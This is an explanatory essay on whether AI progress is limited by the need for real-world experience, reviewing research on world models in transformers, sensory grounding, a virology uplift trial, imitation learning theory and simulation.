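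"Hard limits", however, covers both delays that no law can shorten, such as the wait for a five-year survival result, and limits that societies set and can change, such as how many trials run at once and how much risk volunteers may accept. In 2020 regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists identified the virus. A government that believed AI could cure a common cancer might well allow more experiments than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

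The AI Futures Project doubts that social knowledge is special. It argues that people advance social science mostly by reading history and dealing with others, and only rarely through formal experiments, so a more data-efficient AI could do the same, perhaps better. It points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day and asks how efficient a system must become before it can learn something useful from them. The two sides are closer here than they sound, since Narayanan and Kapoor also count interactions, which include conversations, as a source of new knowledge. But a record of conversations shows how people behave under existing policies, and may be little help in predicting how they would behave under a policy that no government has tried.

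These limits are also why Narayanan doubts that AI will quickly become superhuman at medicine. In his World Bank slides, he attributes the limits of human ability to computation in chess and to knowledge in medical research. Faster machines help directly with computation, but medical researchers also need results that do not exist yet.

### If the argument fails

Even if the argument fails and a laboratory builds a system next year that can do an insurance underwriter's job well from its first day, insurers might still take decades to reorganise around it. Narayanan told Cotra that he expects the effect on the rest of the world to be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". In their May 2026 newsletter post, he and Kapoor likewise base their forecast of slow labour-market change on the speed of diffusion.

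"AI as Normal Technology" supports this claim with evidence that has little to do with learning from experience. It cites earlier research by the same authors, which listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, although much more powerful ones were available. The AI Futures Project replies that such systems are a relic of 2010s debates, and that doctors and lawyers have started using language models without waiting for institutions to approve them. Both observations could be right about different uses of AI, but neither shows how AI acquires its skills.

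The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an economic reason why even a perfectly capable AI system might have slow effects. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double, because people still want buildings. To see why, suppose each unit of output takes one hour of writing and one of construction. Speeding up the writing cuts the total from 2 hours to 1.01, so output slightly less than doubles.

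Slow diffusion and the experience bottleneck are hard to distinguish in practice, because the same event can be evidence for both. Epic, which sells medical-records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals adopt complex models slowly. The example also suggests that a developer may not discover its model's mistakes without access to the places where people use it.

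The experience bottleneck would delay some dangers that slow diffusion would not. Cotra pointed out that the last job takes a long time to automate because the most cautious adopters set the pace, but she was concerned with where the first explosive consequences might occur. She thought harmful uses were especially likely to come early, since regulation and customers' preferences do not hold them back in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In the May 2026 post, they write that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, and their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. If a laboratory could build dangerous capabilities without real-world practice, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would not delay an attacker who obtained those capabilities.

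## What models have learned from text alone

The bottleneck argument assumes that many valuable tasks require knowledge missing from the records available for training. Language models are a fairly direct test of this assumption because their pretraining uses only records. They have learned a great deal this way, but researchers disagree about exactly what they have learned.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, took an extreme position, arguing that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all. They define meaning as a set of pairs

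M ⊆ E × I,

where *E* contains the expressions of a language and *I* the things people intend to communicate with them. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it. Intentions are usually about something outside language, such as a window that somebody should open. Training text contains the expressions without the intentions, so in their view no amount of it can reveal how the two are paired.

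In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, he has no idea what a coconut is, but he gets away with a compliment. Finally an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because he has never connected any of these words with a bear or a stick.

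When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, though they have no direct experience of bears either. The octopus overheard only two people exchanging notes about their daily lives, while a language model is trained on accounts by many people who met bears, including what they tried and whether it worked.

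The strongest reply to Bender and Koller builds on this. Much text records what people did and what happened as a result, and predicting such a record can require modeling whatever produced it. For example, a forum thread about a leaking dishwasher may list the symptoms, three attempted repairs and the one that stopped the leak. A language model will predict the last post in thousands of such threads better if it captures something about how dishwashers work, since memorized phrases won't cover a new combination of symptoms.

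Bender and Koller answered a version of this objection by arguing that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. That is a good argument against memorizing, but a system that has learned a general rule doesn't need to memorize. Public code often includes tests that specify what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could learn something about what programs do from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognize them. The dishwasher thread is similar, since it pairs an action with its result.

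The experience bottleneck depends on how much of the world a model can reconstruct from records, not on whether the model means anything by its words. Someone who asks a model about a wet kitchen floor, for example, wants to know whether its advice works.

### A game board nobody described

Researchers have studied this in small artificial worlds, where they know the right answer. One is Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in Othello games written out as lists of moves. The resulting model, Othello-GPT, is tiny by current standards, with 25 million adjustable numbers according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Its training data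 contained only the names of squares, without the board or the rules.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a second small network, to read the board position from the first network's internal activity. The probe did this reliably, but a probe may find information that the model never uses. So they also altered the internal activity to match a different position. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, Othello-GPT's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so it must have been using its internal representation of the board to choose its moves.

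Later work strengthened the finding. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that the network stores each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, and that simple vector arithmetic is enough to edit the stored position and control the network's moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

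Models trained on ordinary language also capture some of the structure of things outside language. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites work in which Abdou and colleagues recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. Gurnee and Tegmark found a map of the world inside language models. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes this map as emerging when a model's internal representations are projected onto a suitable plane. Presumably a rough map helps a model predict the many mentions of borders, flights and driving times in text.

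These results are hard to reconcile with the view that prediction yields only surface patterns. But Othello is about as favourable a test case as possible. Its rules never change, and the list of moves determines the exact position, whereas a hospital's records don't fully determine the state of its wards. If the nurses never wrote down that a pump gives false alarms, a model that predicted the records perfectly might still have learned nothing about the false alarms.

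### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A model can also predict well without learning what a person would need to know to do the same. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in their data. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time.

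Legality is a weak test of whether a model has learned a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, still makes legal moves more than 99 percent of the time because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore used stricter tests. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow exactly the same continuations, and two that end at different intersections should differ in at least one. The models did much worse on these tests than on legality. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers over other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

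A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did something similar with planets. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. On new solar systems it scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then gave it further training on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, which follows Newton's law

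F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A system that had already worked out gravity should learn this quickly. Instead, its forces were poor. When the researchers looked for formulas that fitted its answers on five samples of solar systems, they found five different laws, three of which left out distance altogether. A comparison system that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

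The same study makes the Othello result look less impressive. When the researchers trained models further to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had learned "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. On small new tasks about the position, a transformer trained on Othello was no more likely than an untrained one to give the same answer for the same board. Othello-GPT may contain a real representation of the board that isn't much use for anything except Othello moves.

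Follow-up studies in 2025 and 2026 complicated both of Vafa's negative results. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of the taxi models and found a good map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 percent accuracy from the network's activity whether the taxi was there. They also artificially activated the code for an intersection and fed in a turn. On 77 percent of streets, the other code that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

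The errors came from the model's tracking of the taxi's position, not from its map. Training journeys typically started 9 moves from the destination, while those in Vafa's map test usually started about 32 moves away. When the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination, the internal signal for its position grew weak and the codes for other intersections interfered with it. The model made an illegal move on 8.5 percent of these journeys, and on 25.6 percent when the researchers kept forcing it onto unlikely turns. Strengthening the position signal removed much of the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also reports that deeper networks did substantially better on the taxi task.

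So for at least one of the models, Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer a bad map from bad routes. Their practical warning still stands, because a model with an accurate map can still get lost if it doesn't know where it is on that map. The errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data, as the experience bottleneck would predict. But more records of long journeys might fix them just as well as actual driving experience.

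Liu and colleagues found out why the planet model had missed gravity. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had no built-in information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. They could read the forces clearly only when they restricted the network to the last two positions. A probe for force scored about 0.9 with a window of 100 positions and 0.999 with a window of two.

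The ellipse-fitting network predicted better over long stretches, and fitting an ellipse is a good method when the only task is to continue an orbit. Newton's law is useful for other problems, such as working out the force on a new planet, but the training never rewarded solving those. Liu and colleagues also knew before they chose the window that two positions are enough under Newton's laws. Someone looking for an unknown law could try many such restrictions, but would need another way to tell which of the resulting networks had learned something true.

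A chatbot can learn Newton's law of gravity from thousands of textbooks, so these experiments are weak evidence about what models know of published physics. They are better evidence about regularities that nobody has written down. For those, the experiments suggest that accurate predictions don't reliably show whether a model has found the regularity or a substitute that works on familiar cases.

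### Words for smell, touch and movement

The feel of a tool in the hand is harder to write down as numbers than a game or an orbit. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models capture the sensory and motor aspects of ordinary words. They used ratings of about 4,442 words from two earlier surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Participants had rated, for example, how arousing a word like "flower" is and how much they experience a flower by smell or through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the participants.

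The study compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of rating types on which there was no evidence that the model did worse. All four models are now several generations old, so the figures don't describe current models.

| Model | Training data | Emotion, size and other non-bodily ratings (7) | Senses (6) | Movements (5) |
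|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4, which had trained on images, was the only model whose ratings matched people's on any of the senses or movements. Its gains over GPT-3.5 were largest for the ratings most closely related to sight, and the strength of that relation explained about 70 percent of the differences in gains. Between PaLM and Gemini, it explained only 26 percent. Images probably helped, but GPT-4 presumably also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. Gemini had trained on video as well as images and still matched people on none of the senses or movements, so adding images and video had not, at that time, eliminated the differences between models and people.

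*The Grounding Gap* found a similar gap in 21 newer models by repeating two experiments in which people describe the properties of abstract words. People typically mention sensations, feelings and social situations, even for a word like "justice", and the models' answers differed from theirs consistently and by a large margin. But the researchers did find features related to the senses, bodily states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. As with the taxi map, a model may contain information that it uses badly or not at all.

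These results are weak evidence about practical ability. A robot could perform surgery without matching human ratings of how words relate to the body, and a model could match every rating without being able to pick up a cup. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on movement, but their data aren't enough to tell which is right. People may seldom describe movements in words, in which case recordings from cameras and sensors could supply what is missing. Or such concepts may depend on having a body, which would be much harder to make up for.

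### Knowing the answer and doing the work

Laboratory biology provides a more practical test, because researchers have measured both what models know about the work and whether they help people do it. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Collins found similar knowledge missing from the published papers on lasers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark has 279 questions, 107 of which need no image, and experts got only 21.1 percent of those 107 right. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that leading models have outperformed experts on benchmarks of this kind.

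This is evidence against the premise that records leave out what practitioners know. But virologists who would get most of these questions wrong still run working laboratories. The questions presumably draw on details scattered across many specialities, which gives an advantage to a model that has read about all of them. They are less likely to cover what every virologist can do without thinking.

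Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI models could help beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks based on work with viruses. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use AI models. These were the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen partly for their scores on the virology test. The researchers trained participants only in laboratory safety and, for four hours beforehand, in how to use a language model.

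The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, though this difference fell just short of significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

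The trial was too small to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 arriving only in August, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do.

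Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some skills better than an exchange of text does, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. That fits the idea that some of the missing knowledge is visual, but a future model could show a video too.

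Models can score highly on the virology test and still have a weak effect in the trial. For each test question, an expert has already noticed a problem, picked out the details that matter and described them in technical language. A beginner may not notice that anything is wrong, or may leave out the one detail that would explain it. The model then gives a reasonable answer to the wrong question, and the beginner can't tell. The models were also sometimes wrong, particularly when a task required analysing genetic sequences.

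Neither the virology test nor the trial measured a system doing the work itself. A model with cameras and robotic arms could see the results of its own attempts instead of depending on a beginner's description, but it would also need to control its movements, whereas in the trial the participants did the physical work. The trial could therefore understate how well models would do on their own, because beginners passed on poor information, or overstate it, because people supplied the dexterity.

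One finding about human beginners counts against a strong version of the premise. Biologists had expected people without a mentor to find growing cells difficult, because it relies on tacit knowledge. More than half of the beginners who had only the internet managed it within eight weeks. They could practise as often as they liked, so they didn't learn from records alone, but those who succeeded needed only weeks to learn what the records left out.

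### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. In their view, a model transmits human knowledge but doesn't explore the world as people do, by trying things to find out what will happen.

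This explains why a chatbot can advise someone about bears, since other people have survived encounters with them, and why it can beat a virologist on a quiz, since virologists collectively know far more than any one of them. It also fits the case of the untested drug, where there is no result to pass on.

Some of the evidence, though, shows models doing more than transmitting what people wrote. The Othello network reconstructed the board from lists of moves that didn't describe it. A model might likewise combine findings from two fields whose researchers don't read each other's work and produce something that no single person knew. The view that models transmit knowledge also fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. A model that has written thousands of programs and seen which ones pass their tests has explored a little, though only in an environment that its developers built.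 Farrell and his co-authors describe what models mostly do now, and we can't infer from their argument how much experience a system would need if it did explore.

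## Watching compared with doing in learning theory

A model that has read every repair manual has learned only by watching, meaning from records of what other people did. The bottleneck argument assumes that watching isn't enough to learn many tasks, and that a system must act in real settings itself. Machine-learning researchers have compared watching with acting for decades, mostly in games and robots and lately in coding agents. They have found two reasons why acting can teach more. A learner's own mistakes take it into situations its teacher never met, and a record of what usually happens may not show what would happen if somebody intervened.

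### How a copier goes wrong

Imitation learning means training a system to do what an expert did. In its simplest form, called behaviour cloning, developers record each situation the expert faced and the action they took, then train the system to predict the action from the situation. Pretraining works much the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

When a system learns to act by copying an expert, small errors can grow because its mistakes affect what it faces next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed this. Most prediction problems don't have this difficulty, since mislabeling a photograph, for example, doesn't change which photograph comes next. Suppose a system learns to steer in a racing game from recordings of an expert who always stays on the track, so it never sees how to get back from the grass.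 If it drifts onto the grass, it has to guess, and a bad guess may take it even further from anything the expert demonstrated. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the copier's error rate, meaning the average probability that it chooses a different action from the expert's in situations that the expert gets into. Assume that no single step can cost more than 1. A pure copier's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

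εT².

If ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this is 0.001 × 100² = 10. A copier that departs from the expert once in a thousand steps could lose the equivalent of 10 steps in a 100-step task. That is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The copier may make its first mistake at any step, and if it never recovers, it loses every later step too. On that assumption, the average loss in the example is about 4.9 steps, or half the limit. In a task of 1,000 steps, the average loss is about 368, so the copier loses about 75 times as many steps in a task ten times as long.

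The remedy that Ross and his co-authors proposed is to let the copier act and have the expert correct it. They called the method DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", and tested it on the games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros. For every situation the copier gets into, the expert gives the action they would have taken. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the copier and repeat. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), this is still a standard way to reduce compounding error in robots. If the copier ends up with an error rate of ε in the situations that it creates itself, the extra cost is at most

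uεT,

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake at the cost of a single step, *u* is 1 and the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.1.

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of correction. An error rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach in the situations that follow mistakes than in those the expert prefers. If nobody can undo a mistake, *u* may be as large as *T*, which makes the two limits equal. For example, if a coding agent deletes an insurer's only copy of the payroll file, expert advice about the next step won't help much. DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, so it is more like an apprenticeship than solitary trial and error.

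### When copying is enough

For more than a decade, many researchers took the squared term to mean that pure copying was a poor way to learn long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this was too pessimistic. They ask how many demonstrations a copier needs, whereas the older result takes the copier's error rate as given. They also assume that training penalizes the copier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, as pretraining does with the next token.

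Their best result requires three conditions. The expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copier's network is capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly, and one set of weights chooses the action at every step, as in a language model. After training on *n* complete demonstrations, the extra cost is then at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where *R* is the highest possible cost of a whole run, |Π| is the number of different behaviours the copier could acquire and δ is the small chance that the guarantee fails. If each step can cost up to 1, *R* equals *T*. A task twice as long therefore needs twice as many demonstrations for the same extra cost, instead of four times as many.

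The proof relies on the fact that the copier and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at least once in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and developers can reduce it using only the expert's runs. In the racing game, a copier that never leaves the track doesn't need to know how to get back onto it.

Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions no method of correction can do better on every problem. If the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the task's length, but in the worst case a learner that can ask for corrections faces the same growth.

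The researchers tested the theory by making tasks longer. The copier did not fall significantly further behind the expert when controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game Beamrider, but it did when closing a series of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert's behaviour becoming harder to represent as the series got longer.

In these experiments the copier had the same kind of network as the expert, so it was certain to be able to copy it. That isn't guaranteed in a hospital. A nurse may respond to the sound of a pump or to a colleague's remark, and if neither is in the records, no rule based on the records will fully match what the nurse did. Foster and colleagues show that, on one natural measure of the mismatch, the resulting loss in performance again grows with the square of the task's length. They also construct a two-step task in which the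 expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to fix at the next step. A corrected learner masters the task after a few attempts, while a pure copier may need an enormous number of demonstrations. They call the example somewhat contrived, but similar cases occur in ordinary work, as when someone who never learns how a colleague guesses which drawer a file is in finds it by looking in the next drawer.

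Copying can be much harder when the actions are physical. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for actions such as the force on a joint, an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in simple and stable systems. The argument about the first disagreement no longer helps, because a robot's force will always be slightly off, whereas a language model can choose exactly the same word as the expert. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also used continuous forces, but its error did not grow this way, which suggests that exponential growth is far from universal.

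*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies one remedy, which is to collect demonstrations that explore beyond the expert's usual path. For instance, a driving instructor could steer onto the grass on purpose and record the way back. The learner would then have examples of recovering from a mistake without having made one.

### Demonstrations against a model's own attempts

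Coding agents are a good test of these ideas because fixing one bug can take up to 80 turns of reading files, editing them and running tests. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far student models drifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert whose work they had trained on. The difference shrank slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising afterwards. They measured this on only ten problems, but the pattern is what compounding error would produce.

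They then let a student start each task and handed over to the expert at a random point. In one case the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept the successful runs and trained the student on the expert's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a student trained on an equal mix of corrected runs and ordinary demonstrations solved 23 more problems than one trained on about the same number of demonstrations alone.

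Practice without an expert did much worse. When Lauffer and colleagues trained students on their own successful attempts, the smaller student improved little, if at all, and the larger one got considerably worse. A student can pass the tests clumsily, and training on that run then reinforces the clumsiness. The researchers had already removed the most repetitive runs, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

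*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares more methods, using two small student models and a larger teacher model. The table gives the share of 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved.

| Training | Who acts | What the student learns from | 4-billion-weight student | 8-billion-weight student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
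| Reinforcement learning | Student | Whether the tests pass | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Demonstrations | Teacher | Teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's judgement of each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style | Student and teacher, turn by turn | Teacher's action at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style students did best, as the theory of compounding error would suggest. But at both sizes, demonstrations alone provided more than 70 percent of the total improvement. The DAgger-style students' lead over on-policy distillation is only 17 or 18 tasks, which could partly be luck, although it appears at both sizes. Reinforcement learning barely helped, probably because such weak students have few successes to learn from. Li and colleagues also used just 293 tasks for reinforcement learning, compared with 2,338 available for the other methods. Its poor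 score is therefore weak evidence about how well it would work in stronger models.

In other settings, reinforcement learning has done better than demonstrations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the images. Models that had learned by practice coped with the changes, while those that had learned from demonstrations tended to repeat memorized rules. But practice worked only after some training on demonstrations, which taught the model to give its answers in a stable format. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the demonstrations to narrow the gap between the two methods without extra practice.

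Two papers from October 2026 also suggest that a model may need less practice of its own than the earlier results implied. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* reports that developers often get better results by collecting a student model's attempts once, before training starts, than by collecting new ones throughout. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, one student had to learn the skills of several teachers, and well-tuned training on the teachers' records worked about as well as training on the student's own attempts. This may work only if the student and its teachers are similar.

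All the coding experiments had two advantages that a hospital or an insurer would lack. The teacher was another AI model, which could correct thousands of attempts, and the students worked on copies of software projects, where their mistakes harmed nobody. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that most real-world settings for language agents have neither a reliable simulator nor a standard way to start again after a failure.

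### When a record misleads

A system that never makes a mistake in copying could still draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing that two things go together from intervening to change one of them. He writes P(death | drug) for the probability of death among patients who happened to receive a drug, and P(death | do(drug)) for the probability if somebody gave it to them regardless of their condition. Suppose a hospital has these records for 1,000 patients:

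| Patients | Died after getting the drug | Died without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 2 of 100 (2%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| All | 122 of 500 (24%) | 56 of 500 (11%) |

Patients who got the drug died more than twice as often as those who didn't, because doctors had given it mostly to the severely ill. The drug helped both the severely ill and the less severely ill. Assuming severity is the only other difference that matters, 16 percent of patients would die if everyone got the drug, and 22 percent if no one did.

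A system could work this out without treating anyone, because the table includes severity. But if the doctors judged severity by eye and wrote nothing down, the hospital would have only the bottom row, and a million more patients recorded this way wouldn't reveal that the drug works. A randomized trial would reveal it, because chance would decide who gets the drug. As with the untested drug, someone has to intervene, but that doesn't have to be the learner.

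### The kitten carousel

The classic evidence that the learner itself must move comes from animals. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked reached out a paw correctly when approaching a surface, distinguished the deep side of an apparent drop from the shallow side, and blinked at approaching objects. The kittens that had been pulled along failed these tests.

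The kitten experiment is good evidence that a newborn animal needs to move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight, but it is a poor analogy for a language model. The passive kitten saw the view change without taking the steps that normally go with each change. A log of a coding agent's work lists every command next to its result, so a system that trains on the log gets the pairing of action and result that the kitten lacked. The tests also covered only the coordination of eyes and limbs. Hein later proposed that different movements support different skills, with walking needed for getting around by sight and limb movements for reaching. A robot with a new arm may well need practice of this kind, but the experiment has no bearing on whether a model can learn medicine from records.

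### Learning to experiment from records

Pearl has argued that a system that learns only from observed data can never get beyond correlations, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that observed data can include records of interventions. The results of a trial are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. The internet has many such records, from scientific papers to threads about leaking dishwashers, so a model could learn from them how to experiment without having run an experiment itself.

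They tested this in small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, which affected one another in different ways in each world. An expert set each variable in turn, watched what changed and then used what it learned to make one variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a system purely to copy such experts. D never affected E during training, but they then let the system act in worlds where D had a strong effect on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the effect and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to any of several simpler rules, including two based on correlations.

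A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The system learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it had never seen anyone test. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Chinchilla, a language model that had only been pretrained. They gave it four worked examples of finding out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. It could then solve a case where the deciding feature had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

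These systems needed training data that included experts' interventions and the results, and in the more complex tasks explanations of those results were also important. The system that copied experts had unlimited examples, and its worlds contained no feedback loops, which are common in hospitals and markets. Follow-up tests showed that it still had to run experiments in a new world, because observing was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect systems that practise to become more robust.

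The theory therefore suggests that acting helps most where a learner's own errors create new situations, or where the records leave out what happens when someone intervenes. The claim that AI must act in real settings is too broad. A system that reads X-rays can learn much from old files, because a wrong reading doesn't change the next image and the files often include the eventual diagnosis. A system that runs a ward changes its patients' condition with each decision, so its mistakes can lead to cases that good nurses rarely see. But it could learn from other wards' records how to check whether a pump's alarm is false, and might then need only a few checks on its own ward.

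## What can be learned in simulation

If developers can simulate a hospital ward well enough, an AI system that must learn from its own mistakes can make them there instead of on real patients. The bottleneck argument depends on the assumption that developers can't build good enough simulations for many valuable tasks. Board games are the clearest case where simulation works. AlphaZero, which Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with driverless cars, became stronger than any human at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

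Three conditions made this possible. The rules of chess are exact and complete, so a simulated game is the same as a real one. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone. And the rules determine the result as soon as a game ends.

AlphaZero also used the exact rules to look ahead when choosing a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it beat. AlphaZero could search fewer positions because it had learned from practice which ones were worth examining.

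The size of a game doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ in chess and 10⁷¹ in shogi, yet the same design mastered both. In Go, programmers had never managed to write down good rules of thumb, so a program had to learn from game records or self-play. A simulator whose rules fit on a page therefore supplied knowledge that nobody had been able to put into words, which is a counterexample to any claim that tacit knowledge can come only from the real world.

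Other kinds of work meet the conditions less well:

| Task | Are the rules exact? | When is the result clear? | What a real error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | At the end of the game | Nothing |
| Picking goods in a warehouse | Mostly, but not for how a torn bag bends or slips | Within seconds | A damaged item |
| Negotiating a contract | No, because the other side may react in ways no rule describes | The price at once, the goodwill perhaps years later | A deal or a partner |
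| Running a hospital ward | No, because much about patients and staff is unknown | After hours, months or years | Somebody's health |

Errors in a simulator harm nobody, and a simulated year can pass in minutes. If developers could write exact rules for how a hospital ward works, slow results and harmful errors would no longer hold up training. They would still have to decide what counts as a good outcome, including how to weigh a longer life against more pain, but writing the rules is the harder part.

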